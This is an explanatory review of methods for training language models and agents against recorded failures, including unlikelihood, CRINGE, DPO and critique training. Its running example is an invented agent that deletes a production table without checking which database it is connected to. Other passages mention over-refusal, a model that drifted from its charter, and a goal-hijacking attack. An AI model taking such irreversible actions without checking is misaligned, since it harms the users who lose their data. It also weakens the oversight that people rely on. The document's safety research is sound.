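*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tries to fix a flaw in the unlikelihood loss, which raises the score of every token other than the bad one. Its loss compares the bad token with the correct one and leaves all other scores alone. That works for repetition, where the original text supplies the correct token, but a recorded bad reply doesn't come with a correction.

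The CRINGE loss fills this gap by taking an alternative from the model itself. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, draw one token from the model's most likely predictions at that position, leaving out the bad one. The draw follows the model's own probabilities. If $s_-$ is the score of the bad token and $s_+$ the score of the alternative, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_- - s_+}\right)$$

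The loss is small when the alternative scores much higher than the bad token. Good examples use the ordinary loss, and a weight sets how much the bad examples count.

By itself, this doesn't deal with harmful synonyms. In the three-word example, CRINGE would choose the synonym as its "good" alternative three times out of four, because the synonym is three times as likely as the safe word. The full method therefore adds further rounds, in which the trained model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training starts again with these added to the data. If the model has switched to a harmful synonym, the classifier can label that reply bad, and the next round will then penalise it.

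Adolphs and colleagues tested this on a chatbot with 400 million parameters, prompting it with offensive messages. They also checked how closely its replies in ordinary chat matched human-written ones.

| Training | Replies to offensive messages classed as safe | Match with human replies in ordinary chat (F1 score, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None of these penalties | 59.4% | 15.9 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 86.7% | 16.5 |
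| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier that scored the replies had also labelled the training data for the extra rounds. CRINGE still did better in a second test with a different toxicity scorer. The ordinary-chat scores suggest that the model had not started giving bland answers everywhere, although all three of CRINGE's published sample replies to offensive messages begin with "I'm sorry". On a separate task about contradictions, repeating the process raised the share of coherent replies only from 95.3% to 96.5%.

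The researchers note that CRINGE depends on the model already being able to propose reasonable alternatives. The version that repeats the training also needs a reliable judge of the model's outputs, which is easier to find for detecting insults than for detecting mistaken deletion commands.

### Most words in a bad answer are harmless

Penalising a whole reply also penalises the words it shares with good replies. He and Glass noticed that common words in the malicious replies they trained against became improbable even in normal conversation. They exempted seven common tokens, so training against "i hate you" penalised only "hate". Welleck and colleagues saw a similar effect when they penalised randomly chosen tokens in their model's output. Penalising 10% of the tokens reduced repeated sequences from 42.9% to 25.3%, but penalising 90% left them at 43.4% and halved the number of different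 words the model used.

Penalising a longer answer for a mistake can also make its good parts less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalising a model's wrong answers to maths problems sometimes made its correct answers less likely. Reducing the penalty on the tokens most responsible for this improved results in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

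A recent method chooses the tokens automatically. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, start by having a model solve a maths problem. The model then writes a short instruction describing a student with a bad habit that would lead to a mistake, such as skipping a check. Two frozen copies of the original model go through the solution and give a probability for each token. One copy sees only the problem, and the other also sees the instruction to be careless. If their probabilities for a token are $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{neg}}$, the method computes a gate:

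$$G = \max(0,\ \pi_{\text{neg}} - \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A comma is about equally likely with or without the instruction, so its gate is close to zero. A token where the model jumps to a conclusion should be more likely with the instruction, and the method penalises it in proportion to the difference.

The gate lets some harmless tokens through, because probabilities near one fluctuate slightly. The ordinary unlikelihood loss would be dangerous here, since it pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most sure of, and those are mainly punctuation and fixed phrases. Pei and colleagues therefore pass it through a sigmoid, a function that keeps its value between 0.5 and 1. With $p$ as the probability that the model in training gives the token, the penalty and its derivative with respect to the token's score are

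$$L_{\text{gated}} = \frac{G}{2-p}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{gated}}}{\partial z_b} = G\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{(2-p)^2}$$

The push is strongest at $p = 2/3$. It falls to about 0.01 times $G$ at $p = 0.99$, compared with 0.99 times $G$ for the unlikelihood loss. Another term keeps the model close to the original, and training collapsed partway through when the researchers removed it.

Training without any correct answers raised average accuracy on seven maths tests by 2.3 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, by 7.5 for one with 4 billion and by 6.0 for one with 8 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model also used words such as "Wait", which tend to come before a correction, about twice as often.

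It is less clear that the models learned from the described flaws, because the method worked about as well when the researchers replaced the careless instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia article. Perhaps penalising any token that becomes more likely when the model is distracted is enough to improve reasoning. If so, the result gives little reason to expect the method to teach a specific lesson from a specific accident. The study also measured only accuracy in mathematics, not harmful text or actions.

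### From the post-mortem to a penalty

All of these losses are computed on the exact tokens of the bad output, so someone first has to turn the invented post-mortem into an example of the failure itself. Penalising the post-mortem's text would only make the model less likely to write sentences such as "it skipped that check".

Without the original session log, an editor has to make up plausible commands, in this case for the PostgreSQL database, and decide which to penalise.

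| Part of the reconstructed log | Treatment in training |
|---|---|
| The developer's request, the rule about reading the database's name, and the configuration file | Context only |
| The command that connects to the database | No penalty, because a careful run begins the same way |
| `DROP`, the first word of the first deletion command | Penalty |
| `TABLE orders;`, the rest of that command | No penalty, because the decision came at `DROP` |
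| The other deletions and the closing message | Left out |

Penalising `TABLE` as well would be a mistake. The model is almost certain to write `TABLE` after `DROP`, so the unlikelihood loss would strongly reduce that token's probability. Some of the probability would go to `SCHEMA`, and a `DROP SCHEMA` command can remove a whole group of tables at once.

Even the penalty on `DROP` has the problem of synonyms. Suppose the model gives `DROP` a probability of 0.6, `TRUNCATE` 0.3 and `SELECT` 0.1. `TRUNCATE` empties a table but keeps its structure, so the customer orders are lost either way. `SELECT` begins the command that displays the database's name. The three-word example used the same numbers, so here too most of the probability would go to the second option, `TRUNCATE`. The developer would therefore need versions of the log with `TRUNCATE`, `DELETE` and other database systems.

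The context is a harder problem. If the address in the configuration file doesn't show which database it leads to, the log up to `DROP` looks exactly like the log of a harmless run on a real test database. A penalty there teaches the model to avoid deleting tables in both cases, when it should learn not to delete them before it has read the database's name. The training data also needs runs in which the agent reads the name, sees that it is the test database and then deletes the tables, with the ordinary loss on those commands. Without such runs, the model will probably over-refuse.

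Negative Self-Distillation might avoid the reconstruction, because it describes the flaw in prose and penalises only what the model itself writes. But a developer would still have to rewrite the post-mortem, because the prose has to make the model worse. It would need to be an instruction to be careless, such as "You are an agent who deletes tables without reading the database's name." If the careless copy read the original post-mortem, it might take it as a warning and become more likely to check the database's name, and the gate would then penalise the check.

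A more promising use of the report is to recreate the situation in a sandbox, where mistakes do no harm, and let the model act. If it deletes the tables without checking the name, the developer has an example of the mistake in the model's own output and can penalise something this model actually does. If it checks every time, the developer has no mistake to penalise.

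## Does it help to pair each failure with a better response?

A penalty makes a recorded mistake less likely but doesn't determine what the model will do instead. A preference pair contains both the bad response and a better one to the same prompt, so it also shows the model what to do. The best-known method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

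### The loss measures only a gap

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y^+$ the better response and $y^-$ the worse one. The DPO loss for this pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model in training gives to a whole response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from just before this training. Each fraction shows how much more or less likely a response has become. The square brackets contain the margin, which is the change for the good response minus the change for the bad one. The sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the reference,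 and higher values keep it closer.

Nothing in the loss depends on the good response alone. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −10, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| | Log-probability of the good response | Log-probability of the bad response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −12 | −20 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Only the good one rises | −2 | −10 | 8 | 0.37 |

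The last two rows have the same loss, but in one the good response becomes about 3,000 times more likely, and in the other its probability drops from 45 to 6 in a million. When both responses become less likely, together they lose about 85 in a million, and that probability goes to responses outside the pair.

DPO pushes the good response up and the bad one down with equal strength, and this strength declines slowly as the margin between them grows. The downward push is the reversed loss from the previous section multiplied by this strength, so it continues even when the bad response is already very unlikely.

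### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss falls but the good responses become less likely. This is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good responses, such as the same refusal worded differently. They call it catastrophic if the probability shifts to much worse responses.

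To see which words gained probability, they trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

The cause is how a model scores tokens. It computes a vector (a list of numbers) from the text so far and scores each token by how well the token's own vector matches it. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the good token's vector minus the bad token's. As an invented example, let the first number in a vector stand for disagreement and the second for some incidental quality. The good token is "No" at (1, 0), the bad token is "Never" at (1, 1), and "Yes" is at (−1, −0.5). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), so the disagreement cancels out. Moving the text's vector by that amount leaves the score of "No" unchanged,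 lowers "Never" by 1 and raises "Yes" by 0.5. Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which helps "No", but this may not be enough to make up for the shift.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the vectors that the model computes along the good response, and $H^-$ the sum along the bad one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

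A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the probability of the good responses fell more in the groups with higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict this drop.

They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. But the models already refused often, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests, and another model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new requests. The training had lowered the probability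 of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and some of that probability had shifted to compliance.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. Adding the ordinary next-token loss on the good responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less.

These are models from 2024, but researchers still find the effect. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured it in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The log-probability of the good responses fell by 11.9, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less likely, and that of the bad ones fell by 26.35. The log-probability of the outputs that were already most likely rose by 5.85.

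Their fix multiplies the bad response's term in the loss by a gate, a number that shrinks once the response has become very unlikely. With the gate, the good responses gained 1.2 to 1.3 units even though the margin grew by only about 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.45, so a smaller margin can go with a better result. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes treating pairs that are too similar as rough evidence about which direction is better, instead of training on them directly.

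The margin can also grow without changing behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to make a small Portuguese-language model refuse harmful requests through DPO. In one, the model had near-perfect training scores on pairs of its own responses but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The report attributes this to a small dataset and a strong prior tendency to comply. A developer therefore has to check what the model writes or does after training, because the loss doesn't measure this.

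### Pairs made from agents' runs

An agent's failure is a sequence of actions, some of which may have been sensible. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) took the simplest approach, comparing whole runs. They first fine-tuned an agent on successful expert runs, then had it attempt the same tasks. When the agent's run earned a lower reward than the expert's, they used the two as a preference pair for DPO. They then ran the newly trained agent on the tasks again to collect new failures.

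With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the agent, the average reward on WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100. On new variations of tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, it rose from 53.0 to 65.0. These rewards measure how well the agent completed its task, so they would not reflect harm done along the way.

The gains depended on a good supply of pairs. Performance declined from the third round in both environments, probably because the expert runs stayed the same and the agent overfitted to them. On household tasks, the agent was already worse after the second round than before it had seen any failures. The WebShop reward of an agent that had never trained on expert runs fell from 17.9 to 12.5 when it learned only from pairs of its own runs. Training it on its own successes instead raised the reward to 48.4, and then training it on the pairs raised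 the reward to 51.2.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a failed run as wrong from its first action. They tried comparing single actions instead, but WebShop reward fell to 8.3 with the same training settings and reached only 62.8 with gentler ones. They judged each action by the run's final reward, which is a poor guide to whether that action was the mistake.

Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, look for the good steps in a failed run. GPT-4, their expert, failed about 65% of the WebShop training tasks, but often did something useful first, such as turning to the next page when every product on the current one was too expensive. To find these steps, the researchers restart the agent they are training from several points along the failed run. If the agent can finish the task from one of these points, the expert's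 steps up to there were probably useful. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the steps in between probably did damage, and the researchers use the later point to teach the agent to recover from a mistake. The agent then trains on the useful steps and successful recoveries with the ordinary next-token loss, which includes no term that directly penalizes the bad steps.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | WebShop tasks completed | ScienceWorld tasks completed |
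|---|---|---|
| All expert runs, including failures | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Successful expert runs only | 46.4% | 61.0% |
| Pairs of failed and successful runs, as in *Trial and Error* | 42.0% | 57.5% |
| Successful expert runs plus the agent's own successes | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| The same plus useful steps from failed runs | 58.4% | 68.5% |

Adding failed runs from GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model, raised the WebShop figure to 62.0%. Training on the pairs did worse in this newer study than training on successes alone, whereas Song and colleagues had found the opposite. The agents in the newer study were told only whether they had succeeded or failed, which may explain part of the difference.

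Selecting steps by whether the job succeeded can miss mistakes that lead to accidents. An agent that skips the check on the database's name usually finishes the job anyway, and the method would then count its steps as useful.

### Pairs scored for safety

Two later studies measured whether agents acted safely. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as freeing as much disk space as possible. A second model scores each run from 0 (a severe harm is likely) to 3 (almost no risk). Plaut collected runs from 27 models and paired runs of the same task whose safety scores differed by at least 2. Plaut then trained four open models on these pairs with DPO.

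Before this training, the models tended to act at the first opportunity without looking for more information. Afterwards they were much safer on new tasks, and 84% of the gain remained after a further round of DPO for helpfulness. But safer models were consistently less helpful, even when the pairs rewarded both qualities. Some runs in the data were both safe and helpful, typically because the model gathered information and then offered the user clear options, but none of the trained models clearly learned to do this.

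Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, built their pairs around a single decision. Their agent performs household tasks in a simulator that detects safety violations. After a violation, GPT-4o identifies the step responsible and gives the agent a short piece of advice. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent chooses again with the advice in view. The researchers then delete the advice, which leaves two actions by the same agent in the same situation. They trained on 475 such pairs, after a short period of imitating the safe actions, and tested the agent on 32 other tasks. The published rates correspond to these counts:

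| Training | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| Imitation of safe behaviour | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| DPO on whole runs | 0 | 21 | 11 |
| DPO on single decisions | 9 | 10 | 13 |

In one task, the agent had to wipe a dirty plate before putting a peach on it. The agent trained on whole runs put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped. The agent trained by imitation wiped the plate but then kept placing the peach. The agent trained on single decisions wiped the plate and finished the task.

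Whole-run pairs may have worked for Plaut because a safe run in ToolEmu often involves a general habit, such as asking before acting, which a model can learn from the whole run, whereas a household hazard may depend on one action out of fifteen. The evidence that pairs work better than imitation is weaker, because the difference is only two tasks out of 32, and the researchers also used those tasks to choose which version of each agent to report. On two larger sets of altered tasks, agents trained on pairs safely completed 35.5% and 46.9% of tasks, compared with 34.7% and 43.4% for agents trained by imitation. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning from a good action, and the contrast with the bad one adds a little.

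### What the bad half contributes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied the two halves of training separately. They took the finished model's answers to new prompts as targets and went back through earlier stages of training. At each stage, they calculated whether the upward half of the next update, which makes good responses more likely, would move the model towards or away from those answers. They did the same for the downward half.

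DPO raises the probability of the better response and lowers the probability of the failure. On prompts like those in the training data, the upward half produced most of the steering effect, and the downward half had no clear effect. On related prompts from another dataset, the upward half had the dominant effect at first while the downward half opposed it, and later they swapped roles. Removing either half while it was opposing the other made the final model's answers worse, so the opposition seems to be a useful restraint.

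They also examined two forms of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new responses during training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates whether each token led to a higher or lower reward than expected, then makes it more or less likely, with a limit on the size of the change. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the average of the group:

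$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose an agent tries the database task four times in a sandbox and reads the database's name in only one run, which earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The careful run has an $A_i$ of 1.73, and each careless run has an $A_i$ of −0.58. If the agent is careless all four times, every $A_i$ is zero and it learns nothing from its failures. A preference pair avoids this limitation because the developer can supply a better action that the agent never takes.

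In both PPO and GRPO, the upward half consistently moved the model towards its final answers, and the downward half pulled it away. The researchers think the downward half keeps the model trying alternatives instead of settling early on answers that have already earned a reward. Adjusting the strength of the downward half during training improved results on preference, maths and tool-use tests, none of which measured harm. The targets were the model's own final answers, so moving towards them isn't necessarily an improvement.

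### Making a pair from an accident

The two responses should differ in the decision that mattered and in little else. The refusal experiment shows what can happen when both make the same decision. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem, where the responses differed in too many other ways. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on safety pairs for the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the source of the responses. When GPT-4o wrote the good responses and the model in training wrote the bad ones, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. A simple classifier could easily tell the good responses from the bad, so the models had probably learned GPT-4o's style. Models trained on the best and worst of their own responses were the safest.

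Human-written responses can cause similar trouble. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote itself when instructed to. The human refusals were improbable text for the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on the model's own refusals had neither effect. But Razin and colleagues had no such trouble with good and bad responses from a wide mix of models. Text the model didn't write may be a problem mainly when it appears on only one side of the pairs.

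For the invented post-mortem, these findings suggest the following:

| Situation | Worse response | Better response | What the model might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name not yet read | `DROP TABLE orders;` | `TRUNCATE TABLE orders;` | Little of use, since both destroy the orders |
| Name not yet read | `DROP TABLE orders;` | An expert's polished note on database safety | To write like the expert |
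| Name not yet read | `DROP TABLE orders;` | `SELECT current_database();` | To read the name before deleting |
| The agent has read the name of the test database | A second request for permission | `DROP TABLE orders;` | To get on with a safe deletion |

The last pair is there to prevent over-refusal, like the harmless deletions in the training data for a penalty.

A recommendation such as "read the name first" has to be turned into an action the agent could have taken at that moment before it can serve as the better response. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) instead takes the good action from an expert's run and has the agent in training choose an action in the same situation. If the agent's choice is wrong, it becomes the bad half of the pair. This method needs a run in which an expert handled that situation well, which public accident reports rarely include.

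The approach in *SafeBranch* needs only a reconstruction of the situation and some advice, and the recommendations in a post-mortem could provide the advice. To guard against hindsight, a model acting as judge rejects a pair if the better action depends on facts that appear only in the advice. In the database case, the judge should accept reading the name as the better action, because the agent's rules already required it, but reject requesting separate test credentials if the agent could not have known that the two databases shared credentials.

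A simulator can return to the moment before a mistake, but a company that deletes the only copy of its data can't get it back. Lee, Jeong and colleagues suggest that for physical robots, a person or a safety monitor could stop a dangerous action before it happens and supply the correction, which would provide both the bad action and the better one without an accident. A database administrator who rejects an agent's deletion command and tells it to read the name first creates the same kind of record.

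## Does training on critiques of mistakes teach a model to avoid them?

Unlike a preference pair, a critique explains why a response is worse. Training on critiques has helped models solve more maths problems. The evidence that it makes them safer is weaker, and some of the apparent benefit may have other causes.

### What the model learns to write

One option is to train a model to write critiques. The model reads a request $x$ and a flawed response $y$, and the loss covers only the critique $c$:

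$$L = -\log P_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

The flawed response appears only in the input, so the loss doesn't train the model to produce it. In Enkhbayar's experiment, by contrast, the model learned to write the insecure code along with the warning.

Another option is to train the model on the revision that a critique leads to. The model then reads the critique as well, and learns to write an improved response $\hat{y}$:

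$$L = -\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, y, c)$$

The invented database failure would look like this in the two forms:

| Training on | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| The critique | The developer's request, the rule about reading the database's name, and the agent's command `DROP TABLE orders;` | "You deleted a table before reading the name of the connected database. Your rules require that check, because the address could lead to production." |
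| The revision | The same text, followed by the critique | `SELECT current_database();` |

An agent starting a task has the developer's request, but no mistake to criticise and no critique to follow. Both forms of training therefore depend on the model applying what it learned about existing mistakes when it chooses its own first action.

A third use of critiques is to put them in the same training sequence as the responses they describe. Chain of Hindsight (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) fine-tunes a model on several responses together with human feedback on them, so that it learns how better and worse responses differ. In the database example, the sequence might contain the deletion, a remark that it skipped the check, and then the command that reads the name. Critiques can also be used in reinforcement learning. The model reads a critique of its failed attempt and tries again, and training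 rewards the new attempt if it succeeds.

### Mistake analysis

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, ran an early safety test of training a model to write critiques. They used Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training that is now very dated. Their method, mistake analysis, has four steps:

1. They gave Alpaca risky requests and told it to make its answers "harmful, unethical and offensive". This raised its share of harmful answers from 47.2% to 72.2% and provided a supply of mistakes.
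2. They showed Alpaca each harmful answer, told it that the answer was potentially harmful, and asked it to explain why.
3. They fine-tuned Alpaca to write these explanations, but removed the hint. The prompt now asked only for a critique of the answer's quality. The training data also included harmless answers to 10,260 risky requests and helpful answers to 52,000 ordinary ones.
4. When they tested the model, they added a reminder that its response should be harmless, ethical and inoffensive.

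The test had 1,523 risky requests. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmless, and people checked its judgments. The comparison included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers according to a model of human preferences, and Critique-Revise, which trains on revised versions of bad answers.

| Training | Harmless answers to risky requests | Helpfulness on ordinary requests (1–10) |
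|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 6.21 |
| Good examples only | 63.0% | 6.27 |
| Critique-Revise | 62.6% | 6.22 |
| RLHF | 64.1% | 6.30 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 65.7% | 6.28 |
| Mistake analysis | 72.4% | 6.38 |
| Mistake analysis, with GPT-3.5 writing the critiques | 74.1% | 6.31 |

Training on mistake analysis beat training on good examples alone by 9.4 percentage points. The model also became slightly more helpful on ordinary requests, and its helpfulness on risky requests rose from 4.51 to 5.39 out of 10, so the gain didn't come from refusing everything.

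The results depended heavily on the quality of the critiques. Without the hint in the second step, Alpaca often missed the harm. For example, it reviewed an answer that gave out a private person's home address and wrote only "The answer is correct." Training on critiques written without the hint produced a harmless rate of 63.3%, about the same as using no critiques.

Keeping the hint in the training prompt also made the method less effective. When the harmful answers came from the original dataset, the harmless rate was 67.4% with the hint and 71.0% without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the hint lets the model label an answer harmful without evaluating it.

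Training on twice as many critiques, covering both Alpaca's own harmful answers and those in the dataset, made 71.2% of answers harmless. That is about 18 fewer harmless answers than when the critiques covered only Alpaca's own mistakes. The researchers suspect that two critiques under the same request sometimes conflicted.

The reminder in the fourth step makes the comparison harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues present it as part of their method but don't mention giving it to the competing models. If they didn't, part of the 9.4-point gain could come from that one sentence in the prompt. The result with poor critiques is some evidence against this, because that model presumably got the reminder too and still scored only 63.3%. But training on critiques that approve of harmful answers may have lowered that score, hiding a gain from the reminder. A fair test would give the reminder to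 the model trained on good examples, and also test mistake analysis without it.

A second experiment used ChatGLM-6B, which already had safety training, and an attack called goal hijacking. The attacker makes a request, then tells the model to ignore it and produce something harmful. ChatGLM gave harmless answers to 68.4% of these attacks before further training, 77.2% after training on good examples, 82.4% after Chain of Hindsight and 85.3% after mistake analysis. The test had only 136 attacks, so mistake analysis beat Chain of Hindsight by just four answers.

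### Does better judgment lead to better writing?

Chen and colleagues explain their results with Bayes' theorem. Let $X$ be the request, $Y$ the reply, and $T$ a tag that classes the reply as harmful or harmless. Then

$$p(T\mid Y,X) = \frac{p(Y\mid X,T)\;p(X\mid T)\;p(T)}{p(Y\mid X)\;p(X)}$$

The left side is the probability that a reply is harmless, which corresponds to judging. The term $p(Y\mid X,T)$ is the probability of a reply when the model has to write a harmless one, which corresponds to writing. The argument assumes that the request is independent of the tag, so $p(X\mid T)$ and $p(X)$ cancel, and that $p(Y\mid X)$, the model's ordinary way of answering, hardly changes during fine-tuning. The judging probability is then proportional to the writing probability, so a model that becomes a better judge should also write better when reminded to be harmless.

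The assumption about requests is false, since a question about planting drugs on someone invites more harmful replies than a question about soup. However, the argument doesn't need it. The exact relation is

$$p(Y\mid X,T) = \frac{p(T\mid Y,X)\;p(Y\mid X)}{p(T\mid X)}$$

The denominator is the same for every reply to a given request, so it can't affect which replies are more probable than others.

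In the database case, suppose an agent has two options. It deletes at once with probability 0.8 and reads the name first with probability 0.2. As a judge, it gives immediate deletion a 0.1 probability of being harmless and reading the name 0.9. If the agent followed Bayes' theorem, a request for a harmless action would make it read the name with probability

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

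If its judgments improved to 0.01 and 0.99, the result would be 0.96. The agent would become much more careful without any change in its ordinary habits.

Without the reminder, the agent in the example would act on its ordinary probabilities and still delete at once 80% of the time. So if $p(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed, the critiques help only when the prompt asks for harmlessness, which makes it even more important to know which models got the reminder. In practice, $p(Y\mid X)$ must have changed, because the training data included harmless answers, and those alone raised the harmless rate by 10.5 points.

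The argument also has a more basic problem. Bayes' theorem holds within a single consistent set of probabilities, but a language model judges in response to one prompt and writes in response to another, and nothing in the next-token loss forces the two sets of probabilities to agree. The same weights produce both, so training on one task may well affect the other, but only an experiment can show whether it does. The agent in the example could become a perfect judge of deletion commands and still delete without checking, even with a reminder. Similarly, the model in the experiment by Baines and colleagues could still recite and endorse its charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

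Chen and colleagues tested the argument by asking models to classify replies as harmful or harmless. Alpaca classified 54.5% correctly before training, 54.9% after training on good examples and 72.6% after mistake analysis. They regard this as support for the formula, but the test measures only judging. The same model also wrote harmless replies more often after mistake analysis, which is what one would expect if judgment carried over to writing.

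The 54.5% result also casts doubt on the claim that the model taught itself. Without a hint, Alpaca was little better than chance at recognising harm. It could explain the harm once the prompt said there probably was some, so an important part of what it learned came from the researchers' choice of prompt.

### Critiques of maths solutions

Most recent work on critiques uses maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models only to write critiques. GPT-4o wrote 50,000 critiques of answers to web questions, mostly about maths, and marked 56% of the answers as correct. During testing, the model solved problems without writing critiques.

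Training Qwen2.5-7B on critiques raised its average accuracy on six maths tests from 37.4% to 48.6%, while the best version trained to imitate answers reached 38.2%. Accuracy rose even though about a fifth of the 50 critiques the researchers inspected contained errors. Training another model on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini also beat imitation, though by less. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers used shorter critiques, so longer training texts can't be the main reason for it.

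Other researchers have found smaller gains or none. The studies used different tests, so the figures in this table are comparable only within a row.

| Starting model | Study | Before training | Imitating good answers | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wang and colleagues | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 32.0% | 33.0% | 34.8% |
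| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Kapusuzoglu and colleagues | 41.3% | 43.7% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 53.2% | 56.3% | 54.2% |

The lower three rows come from *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). Training models to write critiques did worse than imitation in the two models that were already post-trained. It did better in the base models, although the advantage for Qwen2.5-7B was under two points in one study and over ten in the other. The amount of training data may explain part of that difference, since Zhang and colleagues used only 4,000 questions.

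Training on critiques can also damage other abilities. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 76.9% to 55.6% after this training. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model learning to write critiques when users want answers. Wang and colleagues saw a small gain on the same test, but their model started at only 26.6%, so its score had less room to fall.

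Critique-Guided Distillation trains on the revised answer instead. The model being trained, the student, answers a question, and a stronger teacher model critiques that answer and then writes an improved one. The student learns to produce the improved answer from the question, its own attempt and the critique. During testing, it receives only the question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained this way averaged 46.9% on the maths tests and kept an IFEval score of 76.1%.

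The researchers also tested whether the content of the critique matters. They trained copies of the model on the same attempts and improved answers for about 10,000 problems, and changed only the critiques. They repeated each training run three times.

| Critique in the training input | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the student's actual error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Belongs to an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
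| Is the same general phrase every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |

Relevant critiques worked best. Critiques of unrelated problems did worse than a fixed phrase, clearly on AMC23 but only slightly on the other two tests. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so its gaps amount to one or two questions per run. Still, these results are better evidence that a model learns from the content of a failure description than the results from Negative Self-Distillation, where an irrelevant article worked about as well. They also suggest that an accident report that gives the wrong cause could be worse than one that gives no cause.

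### Critiques as a second chance

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Zhang and colleagues propose Critique-GRPO, which uses critiques to get a correct answer. When all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, the model gets a critique of each one and tries again. Training then treats the best new attempts as answers to the original question alone, so the model learns to produce them without a critique.

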